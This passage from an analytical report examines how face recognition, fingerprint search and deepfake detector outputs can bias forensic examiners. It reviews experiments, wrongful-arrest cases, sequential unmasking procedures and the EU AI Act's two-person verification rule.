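Other research has tried to sway experts with information from people instead of software. Stewart and Kukucka describe a 2006 experiment in which Dror and Charlton gave fingerprint examiners pairs of prints the examiners had already judged. This time the examiners heard that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi. They changed 17% of their earlier judgments, and the information had more effect on difficult prints than on easy ones.

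A smaller, more famous experiment provides much weaker evidence. Dror and colleagues showed each of five fingerprint experts a pair of prints that the expert had previously matched in a real case, but said it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched after the 2004 Madrid train bombings. Four of the five changed their decision. Curley, Munro and colleagues, in *Assessing cognitive bias in forensic decisions*, object that five people are too few to generalise from and that there was no control group. Examiners sometimes reverse their own earlier decisions without any prompting, so some of the four might have changed their minds anyway.

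*Testing Potential Contextual Bias Effects During Verification Stage* directly compared experts with novices in an experiment on fingerprint verification, in which a specialist checks a colleague's conclusion. Irrelevant information about the case influenced both groups, but novices more. Experts who received it made four errors and novices made 46, though these are counts, not rates. The information also made experts more reluctant to declare a match. In signal detection terms, it raised their criterion, whereas the label "same" lowers the criterion of lay participants in face matching.

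Professional certification also seems to reduce the problem without removing it. In *Cognitive and Contextual Influences in Determination of Latent Fingerprint Suitability*, Fraser-Mackenzie, Dror and Wertheim asked fingerprint examiners whether a crime scene print was good enough to compare. The examiners were more inclined to say yes when a non-matching print lay beside it than when they saw it alone. Certified examiners still showed effects of this kind, but weaker ones. This is relevant to searches because the software always supplies something to put beside the evidence.

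AAAS concludes from the wider literature that training doesn't make anyone immune to bias. Its main argument is that people have little insight into what has influenced them, so examiners who honestly report ignoring a fact can't know that they did. Curley and colleagues cite a survey consistent with this argument, in which forensic experts were most willing to see bias in other disciplines, less willing to see it in their own, and least willing to see it in themselves.

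Curley and colleagues add that a biased judgment can still be correct, and they are right that many of the studies count changed answers without showing that accuracy fell. The cautious fingerprint experts are an example, because reluctance to declare a match prevents false matches but also causes more misses. Their argument is weaker for search results, because Dror, Wertheim and colleagues knew which prints matched and could count the errors.

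The fingerprint research therefore gives good reason to expect that software can sway facial examiners, probably less than it sways lay people, but it doesn't show how large the effect is. Fingerprint examiners rarely make false matches, whereas facial examiners often do on difficult lists, and suggestions tend to have more influence when the evidence is ambiguous. On the other hand, a facial examiner who has learned from feedback how often the software is wrong may discount it sensibly. Only an experiment that randomly assigned labels or scores to facial examiners could settle this.

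### Journalists and media examiners

For media authenticity, the nearest equivalent is a study of journalists, *Dungeons & Deepfakes* (Sohrawardi, Wu and colleagues, 2024). In it, 24 US journalists role-played breaking-news scenarios, each involving a video that was hard to authenticate. They could investigate the video, consult a deepfake detector that was sometimes wrong, and decide whether and what to publish.

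The journalists were diligent about verification, but they sometimes relied too heavily on the detector. Journalists can also check a video by looking for the original source or phoning someone who was there, which the lay participants in most detector experiments could not do. Having those options evidently doesn't guarantee that a person will give them enough weight after seeing a detector's result.

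Role-play shows how people reason and what they do next, but it is poor at measuring the size of an effect. The 24 people took different routes through a story, so we can't tell how many would have published the same video without the detector. Journalists also do a different job from forensic examiners. They decide what to publish, often within hours, while an examiner reports on a file and may have weeks.

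No one appears to have published an experiment that randomly varies the detector scores shown to forensic media examiners. Claims about how far such scores sway examiners rest on evidence from lay participants and journalists, and on analogy with fingerprints. Recent work on forensic practice does not fill this gap. In the 2026 study by Rettinger, Beaumont and colleagues, one investigator and three detectors judged the same images separately, so the study measured accuracy and disagreement but did not test whether the detectors swayed the investigator. Casu and colleagues described a consultant who reported a face in what they took to be a reflection, but no detector had suggested it.

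Algorithm outputs could sway media examiners either less or more than fingerprint examiners. Media examiners can check a detector's result against the file's structure and history, a second source that fingerprint examiners lack. However, the traces behind a detector's score may be invisible, whereas fingerprint examiners can see the ridges that the software compared.

### What reviewers did after a wrong suggestion

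The best-documented investigation of this kind again involves a fingerprint. After the Madrid bombings, the FBI searched a database for a print from a plastic bag that had held detonators, and the search led to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Three FBI examiners and an independent examiner Mayfield had hired all concluded that the print was his. The authorities held him for two weeks, until investigators found that another man, Ouhnane Daoud, was a better match.

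The US Justice Department's inspector general later found that the two prints were unusually alike, with as many as ten points of similarity. After finding these, the examiners began to see further features in the crime scene print that were present only in Mayfield's. AAAS adds that knowing Mayfield was a Muslim improperly influenced the examiners. Apart from any score or label, the search influenced them by supplying a very similar print, which they then used as a guide to what the blurred one contained.

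Face recognition has led to similar errors, usually with less expert reviewers. Many US agencies don't require users of the software to have any training in comparing faces, and according to Stewart and Kukucka, few of these users have had any.

In August 2025, Maria Cramer and Kashmir Hill reported in *The New York Times* on an arrest that followed a facial recognition search. New York police were looking for a man who had exposed himself to a woman in a Manhattan building. They searched with grainy camera footage, and the software returned six candidates. A reviewer chose one of them, Trevis Williams, as a possible match, and the reviewer's report warned that the match was not grounds for an arrest. Detectives then put Williams's photograph in a lineup, and the woman identified him. Williams was about eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man she had described, and phone records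 placed him about 12 miles away. He spent more than two days in jail in April 2025, and prosecutors dropped the case in July.

The reviewer in that case rejected five of the six candidates and attached a warning. The harm came later, when the police treated the woman's identification as confirmation of the search result. She had not seen the software's output, but her lineup included a man whom the software and the reviewer had selected because he resembled the culprit. Her identification and the search result both depended on that resemblance, so they were not independent evidence.

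In March 2026, WDAY News reported on a bank fraud investigation in Fargo, North Dakota, in which face recognition software pointed to Angela Lipps, a woman in Tennessee. A detective compared the suspect with Lipps's driver's license photograph and social media accounts, and wrote that she appeared to be the suspect based on her facial features, body type and hair. Officers arrested her in July 2025. She spent more than five months in jail before bank records showed that she had been in Tennessee at the time of the fraud.

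The detective's comparison was a weak check on the software because it relied on much the same information. When software has chosen a face for its resemblance, a second look will often just confirm that resemblance. The bank records were an independent check because they had nothing to do with how she looked.

These cases can't measure automation bias, because they became known only after somebody had made a mistake. When a reviewer rejects a wrong candidate, there is no arrest for a newspaper to report. Nobody appears to have published how many wrong candidates police operators turn down. Without that number, we can't tell from a handful of arrests whether reviewers almost always reject the software's wrong candidates or seldom do.

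The cases also lack a comparison. Showing that the software's verdict swayed the detective in Fargo would require knowing what the detective would have concluded from the same photographs without it. The two women may have looked very alike. Edakoth and colleagues' lay volunteers accepted lookalikes without seeing any software output, so a reviewer who accepts one after a search might have made the same error without the software's verdict.

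In a sense the software is responsible even then, since without the search nobody in Fargo would have compared the suspect with a woman in Tennessee. But bringing an innocent lookalike to a detective's attention is a different effect from making the detective more willing to accept her as a match, and it calls for different precautions. Hiding the score might make the detective more cautious, but the search would still return the lookalike.

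## Whether and when the examiner should see the algorithm's output

Forensic laboratories that guard against bias keep a suspect's confession from their examiners, because a confession has no bearing on the pixels of a disputed video. That reason doesn't apply to detector or similarity scores, which software computes from the evidence itself. But these scores can also sway examiners, so laboratories still have to decide whether and when to show them.

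### A measurement or a colleague's verdict

Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues (2022) offer a worksheet for deciding whether and when an examiner should see a piece of information, in *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions*. A case manager rates each piece from 1 to 5 on how strongly it could push an examiner towards one conclusion, how open it is to different interpretations and how irrelevant it is to the task. The higher the ratings, the later the examiner should see the information, if at all. The table gives some of their suggested ratings.

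| Information | Power to bias | Subjectivity | Irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sample from the crime scene | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| The suspect's sample | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Ranks and scores from a fingerprint search | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| A colleague's conclusion about the same material | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| The suspect's confession | 5 | 3 | 5 |

The ratings for search results are based on one experiment, in which Dror, Wertheim and colleagues changed the order of fingerprint lists. Quigley-McBride and colleagues think the finding probably extends to other forensic software, but note that this is untested.

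A colleague's conclusion gets the worst possible rating for relevance, even though it was drawn from the same evidence, because a second examiner's task is to check the conclusion independently and knowing it doesn't help with that. A detector's label is much like a colleague's conclusion, since it answers the question the examiner has to answer. Other software output is closer to a measurement. For example, a map of where the grain of an image changes still needs interpreting, and an examiner who never sees it may miss real evidence of editing.

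If the client wants to know only what the examiner's own inspection shows, the algorithm's score is irrelevant, as a colleague's opinion would be. If the client wants to know whether the file is fake, given all the evidence, the answer should take the score into account, but the examiner can still inspect the file before seeing the score. *Biased and Biasing* (2025), an article on how bias spreads through investigations, points out that information an examiner needs can also cause bias, and recommends starting with the evidence itself.

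### Never, later or from the start

An examiner who never sees the output gives an opinion that a court can weigh alongside the score without counting the score twice. Error rates from tests without software also apply to that opinion. But hiding the output can reduce accuracy. Very accurate labels made Carragher and Hancock's lay participants clearly better at matching faces. If a laboratory hides output that good and nobody else uses it, many avoidable mistakes will go uncorrected.

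An examiner reviewing a database search has to see some of the algorithm's output, because the candidates are themselves output. A lookalike among them can lead to a wrongful arrest even if the examiner sees no score.

Showing the output after the examiner has recorded a judgment preserves the unaided opinion and still gives the examiner a chance to catch an oversight. Mueller and colleagues' lay participants told faces apart much better after seeing a score this way. Stewart and Kukucka, who discuss this option for face searches, accept that it won't necessarily prevent bias. It does let a reader of the file see how much the examiner's judgment changed, unless the examiner reports only the final answer, which may be just as biased as one formed with the score in view.

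Showing the output from the start makes most sense when one person has to decide quickly and nobody will treat the answer as evidence separate from the algorithm's. A passport officer with a long queue can spend more time on pairs that score close to the cut-off. A media examiner with an hour of footage can begin with the seconds that a detector flagged. But the organisation never learns what its staff would have concluded alone. It can't tell an officer who checks every face from one who copies every label, unless it deliberately includes some wrong labels.

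### Someone else combines the two, or the algorithm decides

A laboratory can also keep the examiner unaware of the score and have someone else combine it with the examiner's opinion, by judgment or by formula. This keeps both the score and an independent opinion. However, whoever combines them needs to know how often the examiner and the detector make the same mistakes, and few laboratories have that data. The examiner may also know something that a formula leaves out, such as that heavy compression makes this detector unreliable.

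A bare "fake" or "authentic" from the examiner may add less than one would expect. Take again the detector that is right about 90% of fakes and 90% of authentic files, and the examiner who is right about 80% of each and makes unrelated mistakes. Suppose that half of all files are fake. When the two disagree, the odds that the file is fake are:

Detector "fake", examiner "authentic": 9 × 1/4 = 2.25 to 1

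Detector "authentic", examiner "fake": 1/9 × 4 ≈ 0.44 to 1

The detector's answer is more likely to be right in both cases. The combination is therefore right 90% of the time, the same as the detector alone, and the examiner's answer changes only how certain the investigator should be. To change the conclusion, the examiner has to report how strong the evidence is. A finding that is 20 times as probable in an authentic file as in a fake would outweigh the detector's answer of "fake".

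This arithmetic is the best argument for letting an algorithm decide alone where it is more accurate than people. A person who can overrule it may only make the results worse. People who saw Carragher and Hancock's most accurate labels were much less accurate than the labels.

An algorithm's accuracy in a test carries over only to similar material. In Postiglione and colleagues' study, the average detector did worse on home videos than on YouTube videos, and worse than the average lay person on both. The case for leaving the decision to software is much stronger for clear photographs of faces than for suspected deepfakes. Even with faces, if software decided alone, nobody would be there to notice its mistakes, and someone who found a face that fooled it could use that face again.

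### Sequential unmasking for one suspected deepfake

Sequential unmasking is the most detailed procedure for delaying when examiners see information. In 2021 Itiel Dror and Jeff Kukucka published an expanded version meant for any kind of forensic decision. The examiner starts with the evidence itself and never receives irrelevant information. Relevant information comes later, with the least biasing, most objective and most relevant items first, according to the summary in *Evaluating the validity of testimony* (2024).

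Quigley-McBride and colleagues worked out what this means for a fingerprint search. One analyst runs the search and shuffles the candidates, and another compares them and sees the ranks and scores only afterwards. Suppose an insurance company sends a laboratory a customer's video of a flooded kitchen and asks whether it is a deepfake. Adapted to this case, the procedure could go as follows:

1. A case manager reads the company's letter. The examiner needs to know that the customer claims to have sent the video straight from a particular phone, because the file's structure may contradict this. The examiner doesn't need to know that the company suspects the customer of an earlier fraud, so the case manager removes that.
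2. A colleague runs the detector on an untouched copy and stores the score, the cut-off and the program version where the examiner can't see them.
3. The examiner inspects the file's structure, metadata and images, and writes down each finding. Only then does the examiner open a comparison video from the same model of phone. The examiner records a conclusion and its strength, say "moderate support for authentic", and locks the record.
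4. The colleague reveals how often the detector is wrong on compressed phone videos, and then reveals the score. In this order, the examiner can decide how much the score should count before knowing which way it points.
5. The examiner may change the conclusion. The old one stays in the file beside the new one, with the date and the reason for the change.
6. A second examiner repeats the inspection without knowing the score or the first examiner's conclusion.

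If the examiner's only reason in step 5 is that the detector gave the video 97%, the new conclusion contains nothing that the client couldn't have got from the detector. If the examiner rechecks the video because of the score and finds that the grain around the water doesn't match the rest of the picture, that is a finding about the file, but the report should state that the score prompted the examiner to look for it.

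According to *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making*, the original version of the method also limited which changes examiners could make after seeing the reference material. This limit prevents an examiner from rewriting the whole analysis to fit a score, but it could also stop them from correcting an honest mistake.

Examiners sometimes change their judgments after step 4 for reasons other than the score. Quigley-McBride and colleagues cite a study in which fingerprint experts who judged the same prints twice reached a different conclusion 10% of the time. To measure how much its detector sways examiners, a laboratory would therefore have to ask some of them to reconsider a file without showing them anything new.

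The same steps work for faces, but the examiner also has to finish enhancing a blurred image before seeing the suspect's photograph or a candidate list. Casu and colleagues describe a warning by Marco Fontani of the software company Amped that different ways of enhancing such an image can produce noticeably different faces. An examiner who has already seen the suspect might unconsciously pick the settings that improve the resemblance. For step 3, the examiner could use the checklist of facial features published by the Facial Identification Scientific Working Group (FISWG), which writes guidance for facial examiners.

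### A second examiner who can guess the answer

Blind verification, as in step 6, is harder than it sounds. Gibb and Riemen describe one of the most elaborate systems, used by the Dutch national police. One fingerprint examiner starts the search and another reviews the candidates. If the reviewer finds a match, two more examiners each analyse the crime scene print before comparing it with the proposed match, and neither can open the other's work. Examiners never handle prints from their own region, and the candidate list shows no names.

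But only prints with a proposed match enter this queue, so the two examiners can infer that a colleague has already found a match, even though they can't see who found it or why. A media laboratory would have the same problem if it asked for a second opinion only on files that the first examiner had called fake. It could fix this by mixing other files into the same queue, but that would take more work.

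### The reported use on deepfakes

Two recent articles report that researchers have already applied sequential unmasking to deepfake images. Stewart and Kukucka cite a 2025 commentary by Kukucka and Quigley-McBride for this. Oberlader and Verschuere's (2025) reply to that commentary, *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy*, cites Casu and colleagues.

Casu and colleagues describe the method, but as general advice for forensic science, and they don't report a trial with deepfakes. Their main concern is what they call impostor bias, a tendency to doubt authentic media because AI can now produce convincing fakes. They acknowledge that the idea has no empirical support yet. They recommend deepfake detectors as a remedy. An examiner who suspects everything might well benefit from a detector that labels a file "authentic", but they also report that detectors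 do much worse on fakes from unfamiliar generators, so deferring to the detector would replace the examiner's bias with the detector's errors.

### Hidden scores and shuffled lists

The proposal to remove the scores and shuffle the candidates in fingerprint searches has gained some support. Stewart and Kukucka say that examiners have advocated it, but Gibb and Riemen's own wording is more tentative. They write that the Dutch police are considering the change but still show scores in their candidate lists. They also want more research on how the change would affect examiners' work.

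A rough calculation shows why they might hesitate. Suppose again that the right print is first on a list of 15 in 95% of cases, and otherwise equally likely to be in any of the other places. An examiner who works down the ranked list and stops at the match compares about 1.4 prints on average, compared with 8 if the list is shuffled.

Shuffling the list also makes it riskier to stop early. In a ranked list the right print usually comes before the lookalikes, but in a shuffled list any given lookalike is equally likely to come before or after it. Examiners would therefore have to compare all 15 prints before reporting a match. Where a laboratory already requires this, shuffling adds no comparisons and removes the temptation to skip the lower-ranked prints.

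### What experiments on the order have found

Kokje and colleagues' face matching experiment, described earlier, is a fairly direct test of showing the output before or after a first answer. Its lay participants agreed with the software's errors more often in their final answers when they had answered first. On pairs that the software got right, answering first seems to have helped. About 4% of final answers on those pairs were wrong when participants answered first, compared with 6% when they saw the label from the start. Over all pairs, the error rates were roughly 7% and 8%, respectively.

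These are estimates from averages, and few of the labels were wrong, so the two orders may well be equally good. The experiment provides no evidence that answering first protects the final answer. But the first answer is not influenced by the software, and a forensic laboratory would have a record of it.

Oberlader and Verschuere tested the order of information in a different field. Their 308 lay participants used a standard scoring tool to assess the risk that a fictitious offender would reoffend. Some received only the facts that the tool required. Others also received irrelevant details, either before or after using the tool. These details biased the final assessments, and showing them after the tool was used did not reduce the bias.

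Kukucka and Quigley-McBride objected that their method requires excluding irrelevant information, not delaying it. They added that participants learned the tool's correct result before giving a final assessment, which doesn't happen in practice, and that the study didn't measure how participants' thinking changed as they worked. Oberlader and Verschuere replied that risk assessors often have little guidance on which facts are irrelevant, so they do see irrelevant ones. They agreed that other parts of the method, such as documenting each change, still need testing.

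The first objection is weaker for algorithm output. A laboratory that reveals a detector score at step 4 is delaying information, as the experiment did, and the result suggests that late information can affect a final opinion as much as early information. Unlike the irrelevant details, the score may justify changing the opinion. In both cases, though, it is safer to present the conclusion reached before the reveal as the independent one.

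### What separate judgments cost

Separate judgments require more staff. If the two Dutch examiners disagree about a fingerprint, three more analyse it independently and then meet to discuss it. Up to eight people can work on a single print. The police unit that sent the print can decline this last stage, and often does because other prints have already identified the same person.

Many users of face recognition have no qualified colleague to check their matches. Stewart and Kukucka cite a US government report finding that only 5% of the FBI agents who used the technology had completed training in it. Across seven agencies, untrained users had run nearly 60,000 searches. Requiring a qualified check of every match would mean training many more people or running fewer searches.

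The procedure also fails if a detector decides which files an examiner gets. In the earlier example, an insurance company has 1,000 customer videos, 20 of them fake, and its detector gives a very high score to 12 of the fakes and about 20 authentic videos. If the company sends only those 32 to an examiner, hiding the scores is pointless, because the examiner knows that every video sent got a high one. The examiner also never sees the other eight fakes.

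The company could add 32 videos chosen at random from the rest. The examiner could then no longer infer the score, but would have twice as much work. The extra videos would include a missed fake only about a quarter of the time, but over many batches the company could use them to estimate how many fakes the detector misses. The smaller share of fakes might make the examiner more reluctant to call a video fake.

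Documentation has a benefit in court that may offset some of these drawbacks. Quigley-McBride and colleagues cite experiments in which mock jurors gave less weight to an expert who might have been biased and more to one who had followed a procedure to reduce bias. That response is right only if the procedure works, and an expert could follow the procedure by seeing the score late but still adopt it.

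### Guidance from forensic bodies

In 2015 the US National Commission on Forensic Science urged examiners to "draw conclusions solely from the physical evidence" (quoted by Stewart and Kukucka). That advice rules out considering a confession, but it is unclear whether it also rules out considering a detector score.

The UK's Forensic Science Regulator issued guidance on bias in 2020. According to Casu and colleagues' summary, it recommends shielding analysts from information that isn't directly relevant and carefully recording the order in which they learn things. It also presents sequential unmasking as an option for laboratories. An examiner who wants to see an algorithm's score first could argue that it is directly relevant, but would still have to record when they saw it.

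Examiners are divided on blind testing. Casu and colleagues cite a survey of forensic examiners from 21 countries in which fewer than half supported it. After the Madrid error, however, the FBI laboratory put more emphasis on analysing the crime scene print first, partly in response to the inspector general's findings, according to *Biased and Biasing*.

### The European Union's two-person rule

Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, an organisation may not act on an identification from a remote biometric identification system until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. These systems identify people using a database and without their active involvement, for instance by face recognition on camera footage. The rule doesn't cover passport gates that only confirm a claimed identity, or deepfake detectors.

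The two-person rule does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, partly because technical standards were late. The requirements for the group that includes remote biometric identification will apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. The 2024 text also lets EU or national law waive the rule for police, migration, border and asylum authorities where lawmakers consider it disproportionate. Those authorities are among the main users of remote biometric identification.

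The article requires two people to verify "separately", but it doesn't forbid the second person from seeing the first person's answer, or either of them from seeing the score. The Act's introductory text also allows one of the two to be the person operating the system, who will normally have seen its output. Under the same text, automatic logs of the two verifications may be a sufficient record.

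Howard and colleagues' study gives an estimate of how much seeing the algorithm's output matters. Lay volunteers wrongly judged 19% of pairs of different people to be the same person when they saw no label, and 25% when they saw the label "same".

| How two such reviewers work | Strangers that both accept |
|---|---|
| Separately, without seeing the label | 3.6% |
| Separately, both seeing the label "same" | 6.3% |
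| The second simply agrees with the first, who saw the label | 25% |

The first two figures hold only if the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated. Close lookalikes tend to fool everyone, so the real figures would be higher and the benefit of a second reviewer smaller. Even so, preventing reviewers from seeing each other's answers appears to matter more than hiding the label from them.

Requiring two confirmations also loses true matches. Howard and colleagues' volunteers recognised 72% of same-person pairs when the pairs were correctly labelled, so two volunteers judging separately would both confirm only about 52%. Trained examiners working from good photographs should lose fewer, but a police force that follows the rule strictly will still have to drop some correct leads or find other evidence for them.
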